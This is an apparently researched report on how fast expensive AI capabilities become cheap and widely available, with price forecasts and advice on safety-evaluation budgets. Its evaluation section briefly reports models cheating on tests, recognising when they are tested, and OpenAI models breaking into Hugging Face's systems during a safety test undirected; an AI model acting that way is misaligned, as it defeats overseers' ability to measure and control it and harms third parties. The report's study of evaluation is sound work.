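Publishing a model's weights does not mean most people can run it on their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 44 cards, which alone would cost about $110,000.

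Home users have to wait until a much smaller model has the same ability. Epoch AI estimated that wait in August 2025 by comparing the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind. The four measures were GPQA Diamond; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general knowledge test; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index; and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarises the result as a lag of a year or less on these measures.

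According to the original text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, anyone with an RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could match the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest models compared for that card had 40 billion parameters, which fit in 20 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. All four measures were public tests or popularity votes, the kind on which open-weight models look best.

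Speed is a further obstacle for capabilities that depend on inference-time compute. o3-preview's large run used about 57 million tokens on each puzzle. A home computer generating 50 tokens a second, one attempt at a time, would need 13 days per puzzle. Running attempts in parallel would shorten this, but a home user would still do better to wait for a model that needs fewer attempts.

### The access effect and the performance effect

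Capabilities spread, yet the richest developers usually have something better. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, derive both facts from a single relationship between the money spent on training a model, i, and its performance, p:

p = f(i)

Every year, better chips and algorithms increase the performance that a given budget buys. The access effect is that any given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that those with the largest budgets can reach performance that no one could before.

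Training costs have fallen quickly enough for both effects to be large. The cost of training a program to label images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors who all want "Capability X". A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor has a moderate budget, and an individual has very little. At the start, none can train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets it first, then the secondary actor and finally the individual. Their example has no figures, so those in the table are based on an assumed starting cost of $1 billion to train a model with X, falling threefold a year.

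| Actor | Training budget | Years until it can train X |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | 2.1 |
| Secondary actor | $1 million | 6.3 |
| Individual | $1,000 | 12.6 |

By the time the secondary actor reaches X, the large investor can train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start, 100 times the original price of X. Replacing C0/C1 in the lag formula with the ratio of two actors' budgets gives the lag between them. The lag between the large investor and the secondary actor is 4.2 years as long as their budgets stay constant. If the large investor triples its budget every year, it reaches X after about one year and the lag grows to 5.2 years.

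Real waits are far shorter than this. An individual who had to train their own AI model would get a capability a decade after the large investor, but home users have been getting frontier scores within about a year. The predicted waits are long because Pilz and colleagues assume at first that people can use only the models they train themselves. They later drop that assumption, since companies sell access to their models and some publish the weights. In practice, then, when individuals get a capability depends mostly on when a well-funded developer releases it for free, and much less on their own budgets.

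The leader's advantage can also disappear when performance nears a ceiling, because the performance effect weakens while the access effect continues and lets everyone else catch up. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one is now hardly worth paying for.

### Do small budgets converge on the frontier?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models as a whole are approaching something like a ceiling. Their "meek" models are those that people train or run on a fixed budget. They start from an empirical law for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

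L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the computation used in training. The loss cannot fall below 1.7, and each doubling of C removes about 10% of the loss above that floor. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for everyone. The leading developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, while the meek developer always spends $1,000. If both start with $1,000, the formula gives these results.

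| Years since the start | Leader's spending | Meek model's extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage shrinks after 3.3 years even though its relative spending keeps exploding, because both models are closing in on the same floor.

Convergence is faster for someone who only runs models. Take a user who will pay 1 cent per million tokens. Suppose that a fixed price buys a model with nine times as many effective parameters each year, in line with the slowest fall in Epoch AI's 2025 price data. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to parameters, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. The training compute behind the user's model therefore grows 81-fold a year, and better algorithms raise the growth in effective compute to 227-fold,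 compared with 14-fold for the leader. If the leader began a million times ahead, the user would catch up in about five years and could then run the best model available.

That result depends on how fast prices fall. The user gains on the leader only if the price falls more than about 2.2-fold a year. If it falls 5-fold a year, the low end of the later estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, the user would catch up in almost nine years. If it falls only 1.7-fold a year, matching the 40% one-year drop in Zhu's hedonic index, the user would not gain on the leader.

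The larger uncertainty is whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. The argument assumes that all models learn from the same fixed set of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from their own practice, as today's reasoning models do. They also expect exceptions in contests, where a slight edge can win nearly every game, and in tasks with many steps, where the leader's advantage lasts longer.

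Their own data are mixed. Models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens closed in on the best score on MMLU-Pro, but some convergence is inevitable on tests with a maximum score. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap appeared constant or growing.

The gap between open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index has not narrowed either. It averaged 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. This is only a loose test of the argument, because open-weight developers also raise their budgets.

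### Availability runs ahead of use

When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it was cheap, free to download and, by Raschka's count, 130 days behind the best closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they are analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis and follow the industry closely. Since price and access were not obstacles, the more likely reason for R1's limited use is that it could not yet do long jobs reliably enough.

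In August 2026 they judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. By this account, open-weight models took about a year and a half after R1 to become good enough for work that customers were already paying for closed models to do, even though they usually trailed closed models on benchmarks by only a few months over that period.

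How quickly a capability spreads also depends on how much customers have to change to use it. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, and they soon leave a leading model for newer ones. A company that has never used AI for a job has to work out how to divide the job up, who will check the results and what happens when they are wrong. Those checks do not get cheaper as token prices fall, so lower prices give the company less reason to hurry than they would if tokens were the only cost.

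## How long will a new expensive result stay scarce?

Price is only one obstacle to everyday use of a demonstrated capability, but we have enough price data to attempt a forecast. The o3-preview result on ARC-AGI-1 is a good worked example because the outcome is known. It cost $4,560 a task in December 2024, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for $11.64 a task. When should a forecaster have expected the price to fall that far?

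The cost had to fall by a factor of 4,560/11.64, or about 392. The lag formula uses the natural logarithm of this factor, 5.97. As a rough check, a 392-fold drop is about 8.6 halvings, so if costs halve every three months, the wait is about 26 months.

### The central forecast

Roodman and Bye put the average fall at 13-fold a year, or 2.56 in log units. Dividing 5.97 by 2.56 gives 2.3 years, or 28 months. This forecast and the other worked figures below are this report's own calculations from published numbers.

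Their finding that the fall in cost slows with age gives another estimate. A fall of 66% a quarter leaves 34% of the cost, so the continuous rate of decline is −ln(0.34) = 1.08 a quarter, or 4.32 a year. A fall of 32% a quarter gives a rate of 1.54 a year. Suppose the rate falls evenly from 4.32 to 1.54 over two years.

- In the first year the average rate is the one at mid-year, 3.62, so the cost falls 37-fold, to $122.
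- In the second year the average rate is 2.24, which brings the total fall to 350-fold and the cost to $13.
- The remaining fall, from $13 to $11.64, takes about another month at 1.54 a year.

The slowing path therefore reaches the target after 25 months, only three months before the constant rate does. Their prices differ more before then. After one year, the constant rate gives $351 a task, almost three times the price on the slowing path.

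Other published rates shift the date by much more. Epoch AI measured token prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, which gives a wait of 33 to 11 months. At the 5-fold to 10-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found, the wait is 45 to 31 months. The hedonic indices, which describe the market as a whole, give longer waits. The 71% yearly fall that Zhang and colleagues measured gives almost five years. Zhu's index fell 52% a year (0.73 in logs) with August 2026 included, which gives about eight years. Without that month, the wait is nearly twelve years.

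For difficult programming, the LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies that a new expensive result stays scarce for about 17 months. The post also gives cost halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months for the Aider Polyglot exercises, depending on how one fits the line. These imply 21, 12 and 9 months of scarcity.

### Checking the forecast against what happened

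The actual wait was about 12 months. At that point the constant-rate forecast was 30 times too high and the slowing one about 10 times too high. One result can mislead, so the table repeats the calculation for six other results whose costs appeared in earlier sections.

| Score to match | Time elapsed | Forecast fall, constant rate | Forecast fall, slowing rate | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
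| ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's large run | 12 months | 13-fold | 37-fold | 392-fold |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's small run | 19 months | 58-fold | 163-fold | 1,300-fold |
| ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 Pro | 8 months | 5.5-fold | 13-fold | 390-fold |
| GPQA Diamond, 75% | 18 months | 47-fold | 136-fold | 725-fold |
| Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra | 11 weeks | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 6.7-fold |
| FrontierMath, 27% | 8 months | 5.5-fold | 13-fold | 3-fold |
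| MMLU, GPT-3's score (token price) | 35 months | 1,800-fold | 1,400-fold | 860-fold |

In five of the seven cases, the cost fell faster than either forecast. The slowing path was closer in all five but still underestimated the fall by a factor of 3 to 30. In the other two cases, the cost fell more slowly than forecast. On FrontierMath, a company that planned around the slowing path would have paid four times its budget.

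This is a weak test. Writers picked most of these examples because the price fell strikingly, and they would seldom write about a case where it barely moved for a year. The forecasts also aren't true hindcasts, because Roodman and Bye estimated their rates from data that run into 2026. A forecaster in early 2025 would more likely have used Epoch AI's median at the time, 50-fold a year, which gives 18 months for the 392-fold fall. That is closer to the actual time, although the median is for token prices, not the cost of a task.

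### Why o3's cost fell so fast

Most of the error comes from treating $4,560 as the price of a single attempt, when it paid for 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. The newsletter article *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* presented the later drop as a stark gain in computational efficiency. The average rates do include such gains, but most of the scores used to calculate those rates did not depend on a thousand attempts.

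OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked, but ARC Prize guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, including dead ends, while another model judged which were promising. If that guess is right, a model with better judgment could skip most of the search, and the cost would drop all at once when that model was released.

A forecaster can allow for this by making a slow forecast and a fast one. The slow forecast assumes the next model still needs all the extra attempts, so the full 392-fold fall in cost takes 28 months at the average rate. The fast forecast assumes the next model needs only a handful of attempts from the start. The cost then has to fall only 2.3-fold, from $27 for the six-attempt run to $11.64, which takes about four months. The actual lag was 12 months. It could hardly have been as short as four, because using only six attempts lowered the score by 12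 points, and OpenAI had to train a better model to recover them.

The faster forecast does not apply to a result that comes from one long attempt, such as a large programming job, and even the slower one may be optimistic. If only chips and algorithms lowered the cost, at the rate of 4.6-fold a year seen among open-weight models, a 392-fold fall would take almost four years.

ARC was also an unusually attractive target. The Decoder reports that Poetiq, a startup whose software had already raised Gemini 3 Pro's score, soon got GPT-5.2 to 75% on ARC-AGI-2 without specially training the model. Outside companies don't typically adapt each new model to a benchmark within weeks.

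### How wide should the range be?

The variance of a random-walk forecast's error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m), which lets us give a range of dates instead of a single one. Detailed AI prices go back about three years, so m, the number of years of past data, is 3. For now, we assume that K, the yearly volatility, is 1.

One year ahead, the variance is 1 + 1/3 and the standard deviation is 1.15, which gives a factor of e^1.15, or 3.2. The forecast of a 13-fold fall becomes a range of 4-fold to 41-fold, which should contain the actual fall about two times in three. Two years ahead, the standard deviation is 1.83 and the factor is 6.2, so the forecast of a 169-fold fall becomes a range of 27-fold to 1,050-fold. A task that first cost $4,560 would then cost between $4 and $168.

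The choice of K matters more than any other assumption here. Farmer and Lafond fitted the relationship between speed of improvement and volatility in two ways. Extended to a 13-fold yearly fall, the fit on logarithmic scales gives a K of 1.0 and the straight-line fit gives 2.0. Both values are extrapolations, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved at a third of that speed.

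AI's price history points towards the higher value. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell over 21 months in five steps of 0.92, 0.92, 2.48, 1.35 and 0.08 log units. If such steps arrive at random moments, the variance of a year's change is the sum of the squared steps divided by the number of years. The squares add up to 9.7, so the variance is 5.5 a year and K is about 2.4. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the single week in which Claude 3 Haiku undercut Mistral Large. This estimate is rough because it uses five steps on one benchmark, but it would be hard to argue from this record that K is as low as 1 for AI prices.

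The cost of reaching a given score will keep falling in steps, because the prices of models already on sale hardly change. It drops when someone releases a better-value model, then stays flat until the next one. A forecast of "28 months" means that by about then, some release will probably have lowered the cost enough.

The table converts these ranges into dates for a result announced in December 2026 at $4,560 a task. The columns give the dates by which the chance that a task costs $11.64 or less reaches one in six, one half and five in six.

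| Assumptions | One in six | One half | Five in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 13-fold a year, K = 1 | August 2028 (20 months) | April 2029 (28) | April 2030 (40) |
| Constant 13-fold a year, K = 2 | March 2028 (15) | April 2029 (28) | April 2032 (64) |
| Slowing decline, K = 1 | April 2028 (16) | January 2029 (25) | January 2031 (49) |

With the slowing decline and a K of 2, the one-in-six date comes after 12 months, exactly when the o3 result got cheap. On those assumptions, the o3 result got cheap early, but not extraordinarily so. The five-in-six date on the same assumptions is more than 12 years away, which suggests that the formula doesn't hold over so long a period. A random walk can also go up, and with a K of 2 and a steady 13-fold fall it gives a 13% chance that the cost will be higher after a year than at the start. In practice, the lowest price for a score can rise only if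 a seller withdraws the cheapest model or charges more for it. The late dates in the table are therefore too pessimistic, and the early ones are more believable.

The formula also treats K as known, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the same short record, which makes surprises more likely in both directions. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails, with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Three years of data give only two degrees of freedom, so the tails are very fat. With a K of 1 and a constant rate, a 392-fold fall within a year had a chance of about 1 in 600 under the normal curve and about 1 in 20 under the t distribution.

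A reasonable planning estimate is that a new expensive result will stay scarce for a median of about two years, with a one-in-six chance of less than 15 months. Shorter estimates suit results that needed many attempts. The case for a longer estimate is strongest when the work is long and done in one go.

A capability may become downloadable before it gets cheap. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks. On the slowing path, a task that cost $4,560 when first demonstrated would still cost about $265 nine months later. Someone who downloaded a matching model then could use it without a company's permission, but would still pay a lot for each task.

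### Forecasting from use instead of time

Every forecast so far is based on time, but under Wright's law costs fall with cumulative production, which for AI might mean the total number of tokens that models have processed. If that total grows 10-fold a year while costs fall 13-fold, the exponent b is ln(13)/ln(10), or 1.11. The learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time cumulative production doubles, is then 1 − 2^(−1.11), or 54%. It was 44% for transistors and 23% for solar modules.

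This gives the same dates as before if use keeps growing 10-fold a year, but later ones if growth slows. If growth slowed to 3-fold a year, costs would eventually fall only about 3.4-fold a year (3 to the power 1.11). The decline in costs would slow gradually because the cumulative total takes time to adjust. In the first year after the slowdown, the total would still grow 5.2-fold and costs would fall 6.3-fold. In the second year, costs would fall 3.9-fold. The 392-fold fall would take 4.2 years instead of 2.3.

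The 10-fold figure is an assumption, because an exact calculation would need a running total of tokens across the whole industry, and the available stand-ins measure computing capacity or money. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. It also estimates that spending on computing is growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, though that money pays for training as well as answering questions.

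| Stand-in for growth in use | Yearly growth | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative assumption | 10-fold | 54% |
| Capacity for running agents | 4.6-fold | 69% |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 72% |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 80% |

Tokens have probably grown faster than any of the last three, because each dollar and each chip now produces more of them. The learning rate can be 54% or 80% depending on the stand-in, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant. Whichever row is right, if growth in use halved in log terms, so would the fall in cost, from 13-fold a year to about 3.6-fold once the momentum had gone, and the 28-month wait would roughly double.

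That conclusion depends on growing use causing costs to fall, but falling costs could easily be causing use to grow. If every 1% cut in price led people to use 0.9% more AI, a 13-fold price fall would by itself raise use 10-fold. Comparing cost with use would then give a learning rate of 54%, even if nobody had learned anything from serving all those tokens. CatalystNeuro argues that cheaper AI leads people to spend more on it in total, which would require use to respond even more strongly to price. Under Wright's law, a slowdown in use would slow the fall in prices, but use might have slowed only because prices had already stopped falling.

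Wright's law also changes the error range. Lafond and colleagues showed that the part of the error due to a badly estimated learning rate grows with future growth in production and shrinks with past growth. If growth in use slows from 10-fold to 3-fold a year, that part falls from 1.33 to 0.52 for a forecast two years ahead, and with a K of 1 the standard deviation falls from 1.83 to 1.59. The forecast looks more precise only because the formula treats future use as known, whereas a forecaster in 2026 has to guess it.

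### Where the method breaks down

**The first cost is unknown.** ARC Prize has priced the o3 run three times, because OpenAI never sold the model. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, those prices imply waits of 27, 37 and 28 months until a task costs $11.64. A forecaster who used the March 2025 price would have added ten months to the wait, although the technology had not changed. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On 400 public puzzles, the same configuration used 24 million tokens a task instead of 57 million and cost $1,900 instead of $4,560, which shortens the wait by four months. Each factor of ten in the first cost changes the wait by about eleven months. If a developer publishes no cost, the uncertainty may be several factors of ten.

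**No comparable tasks exist.** Tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score requires a test that later models can also take. Once a proof of an open problem is published, anyone can read it for free, so the cost of producing it again can't be meaningfully compared with the original cost. The cost of proving results of similar difficulty might still fall, but measuring that requires unsolved problems of known difficulty, and a problem's difficulty is hard to know before it is solved. The usual compromise is to use problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published.

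**Nobody tries to reproduce the score cheaply.** The recorded cost of a score falls only when somebody runs a cheaper model and reports the result. According to the post on coding costs, the Aider Polyglot records lack many small, cheap models that could probably reach the lower scores for less. The ARC Prize leaderboard leaves out the most expensive first results because of its $10,000 limit. Missing cheap runs make the measured lag too long, and missing expensive runs can make the fall in cost look too small or hide it altogether.

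**The method changes.** New machines made any 2007 forecast of DNA sequencing costs wrong, and AI research changes its methods more often than sequencing did. Chollet and colleagues describe 2025 as the year of the "refinement loop", in which a system writes a program for one puzzle and keeps improving it. Few people extrapolating from 2024 would have included that. A new method can also raise costs before it lowers them, as Poetiq's version of the refinement loop did. o3 was also a change of method. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra computing would have got o3's scores out of GPT-4, so before December 2024 there was no initial cost to forecast from.

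### Forecasts that people made in public

Few people have published forecasts specific enough to check, and those few concern o3. Ord calculated, as an illustration, that the cost gap between o3 and a human solver would close in about five years. It closed in about 14 months, when Claude Opus 4.6 beat o3-preview's score for $1.88 a task, less than the $3 Ord had assumed for a person. The method was sound, but costs fell faster than the 4-fold a year it assumed.

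Other people had predicted that the price would soon come down. In April 2025 Ord pointed out that ARC Prize had instead raised its estimate. By December the price had fallen as predicted, though "soon" is hard to score. On the day of the o3 announcement, ARC Prize had similarly advised readers to plan for such capabilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". Within a year, Pang's program library matched the small run for less than ARC Prize had paid people.

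Forecasts about cheap solutions were also too pessimistic, as the offline ARC-AGI-2 contest showed in December 2026. All of these forecasts concern the field's most famous puzzle tests, where forecasts based on average rates were also too slow.

In August 2026 CatalystNeuro made a more precise forecast, which has not yet come due. It estimated that the cost of reaching any given score on Artificial Analysis's index would fall 100-fold in about a year. Its evidence was a score that cost $1.22 a task in February and $0.022 by August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. The slowing path would have given about a 7-fold fall over the same period. That score is an easy test of the forecast, because its cost needs to fall by less than half again by February 2027 to complete the 100-fold drop. A harder test is the top score at the time, 63.1 for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. If CatalystNeuro is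 right, some model will match it at a hundredth of the original cost by about August 2027. At 13-fold a year, that would take until the middle of 2028. By December 2026 an Artificial Analysis index gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 368, so checking the forecast will probably require rerunning the older tests.

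## How much should evaluators spend on a test?

If expensive results become cheap in about two years, a safety test that allows only a few dollars of computing per task soon goes out of date. Suppose a model fails to break into a simulated computer network when an evaluator caps each attempt at $5, but would have succeeded with $400 of tokens. If costs fall 13-fold a year, that success will cost about $31 after one year and $2.40 after two. The test result was accurate at the time, but it didn't show that people would be able to do the same task for under $5 within two years.

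### A preview of cheaper models

Evaluators can anticipate falling costs by spending more on each task than an attacker would today. If an attacker might pay A dollars for a task, and costs fall by a factor of g each year, a test meant to stay valid for t years needs a budget of about A × g^t per task. For an attacker with $100, a test valid for one year needs $1,300 per task at the 13-fold rate and $500 at a 5-fold rate. A test valid for two years needs $16,900 or $2,500.

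High costs can even help. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that if the first human-level systems cost more than human workers, researchers and policymakers could study the systems before they changed society.

An expensive test of today's model is a limited preview, because the cheap version of an ability usually comes from a later model, and so the test is a forecast about the model's successors. As METR points out, successors seem to do more than repeat old results for less money. They also reach some scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price.

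*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found the same pattern at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It checked whether newer models solved more tasks, solved the same tasks more reliably or used fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this comparison but used fewer tokens on only four.

In an experiment by METR (2026), AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, and their gains kept growing into the thousands of dollars. Spending more on GPT-5 within that limit would not have revealed what its successors could do. A high-budget test therefore gives a minimum for what later models will do cheaply. It can also give too early a date for when an ability becomes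 cheap, if that ability depends on one long job whose cost falls slowly.

### What extra tokens reveal

The best evidence on test budgets comes from hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that runs similar tests, published results from rerunning some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

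Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling. If a company's rules required extra safeguards at 20%, the model would reach that threshold at about 14 million tokens, and a tester who stopped at 2 million would not know it was close.

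The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. The upward trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

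Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI found that the tokens required grow with the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI uses as a test, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

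Outside hacking, results vary much more. McFadyen and colleagues compared testers' usual budgets with much larger ones on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
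| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains differed widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on them when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

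AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, tests with small budgets are most misleading for hacking, one of the abilities that safety testers worry about most. Repeated attempts also help more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, compared with 9 points when it didn't. An attacker trying to break into a computer usually gets that feedback automatically.

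It is hard to predict when spending more will stop raising scores. The blogger joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the team working on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, expected scores to level off quickly as they spent more. When they collected more data, the scores kept rising.

### The software around the model

Money can't make up for a poor test setup. A model works inside a harness, the software that passes it instructions, carries out its actions and manages its memory. On ARC-AGI-3's video games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

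With reasoning effort turned off, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, and the run cost ARC Prize less than half as much. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the second used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI had already run into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

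OpenAI had a commercial interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's explanation. ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both harnesses. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

A safety test that uses a poor harness can miss an ability that is already cheap to use. Attackers may find the right settings on their own, without waiting for a new model or a lower price.

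### What thorough testing costs

Cottier (2025) argued in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that testing gets more expensive just as the abilities it should reveal get cheaper. Cottier estimated that thorough, timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year, and warned that without it people would struggle to foresee effects about to become widespread.

A single run seldom costs much. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average was around $10 and the maximum was under $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks came close to $100. The expense comes from running many tasks several times. AISI's 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, take 355 runs, which would cost about $3,550 per model at the average price and $21,300 at $60 a run.

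Other tests, such as METR's $10,000 attempts at speeding up training, cost far more per run. Gundlach and colleagues found that running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars, and they worry that these costs shut out small academic groups.

Writing the tasks can cost more than running them. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a customer asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted them.

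Time and access also limit what testers can do. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a single connection that has usage limits and is shared with other testers. METR's $10,000 runs took five days each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these conditions to companies giving access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, which a larger budget would not fix.

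AISI is looking for ways to spend less on tests. One is to predict a model's success at high budgets from cheaper runs, although the RE-Bench team's experience suggests that such predictions can be wrong. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more computing doesn't let the model solve new tasks.

Irregular suggests comparing the cost per success, or cost-of-pass, at several budgets. In this invented example, every attempt uses its full budget.

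| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2% | $100 |
| $10 | 20% | $50 |
| $50 | 40% | $125 |

The $10 budget gives the best estimate of what an attacker would have to pay. But evaluators still need the $50 runs to find the limit of the model's ability, because tests at $10 alone would not reveal that it can succeed 40% of the time.

### Abilities that nobody can afford to misuse

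An evaluator who keeps spending more on a test may eventually find an ability that is too expensive to misuse. Suppose a model can find one zero-day for every $1 million of tokens. A criminal could buy one for $100,000 or less, so the model would not help them. Withholding the model would deprive honest users of its other abilities, and frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore real ones.

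This objection is strongest for harms that depend on scale. A model that needs $50 of computing to write each fraudulent message is useless to someone who wants to send a million of them.

A high price per answer is a weaker deterrent where one success is enough. Ord points out that someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon needs good performance on only a few tasks, so the price may not put them off. High prices also deter wealthy buyers less, and Canal expected to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for zero-days.

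The price will fall too. If costs drop 13-fold a year, the $1 million zero-day will cost $100,000 after 11 months and $50,000 after 14. If they drop 5-fold a year, reaching those prices will take 17 and 22 months.

The price outsiders pay to use a model also doesn't matter if the danger comes from the model itself, because its developer can always afford to run it. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test in July 2026, without anyone directing them to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal tests, so outside testers should start before the model is finished.

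An evaluator can measure an ability at a high budget, record the cost per success, and reserve the strongest response for abilities that attackers could afford to use now or before the next test. Cerruti warns in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model that seems safe in a limited test may become unsafe when attackers spend as much as is economically rational. That amount depends on what a success is worth to them and what the alternatives cost.

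### Publishing the curve

That approach works only if evaluators publish costs. Gundlach and colleagues call for price and resource data alongside benchmark scores, because without them readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more spending. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets, and comparing old and new models at the same budgets and with the same rules for feedback and repeated attempts. Scores at high budgets suggest what a well-funded attacker could do, and scores at low budgets suggest what almost anyone could do.

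METR has described several ways to reduce such a curve to one number. One is the expenditure-adjusted score, which subtracts the cost of a result from its value. If a buyer thinks each point on a test is worth v dollars, and s(x) is the score that x dollars buys, a simple version is

adjusted score = the largest value of s(x) − x/v

In the invented example below, each point is worth $2. The last column assumes that later models match each curve at a thirteenth of the cost.

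| Model | Score at $1 | Score at $10 | Score at $100 | Adjusted score now | Adjusted score after costs fall 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 56 |
| B | 30 | 55 | 80 | 50 | 76 |

At current prices, the best choice for both models is to spend $10, which subtracts 5 points from the score. A test with a $1 limit would rank A above B. After costs fall, the score that B used to reach for $100 costs $7.69, and B's adjusted score rises by 26 points although no model has gained a new capability. The result depends heavily on v. An attacker who valued each point at $10 would spend $100 on B even before costs fall, for an adjusted score of 70.

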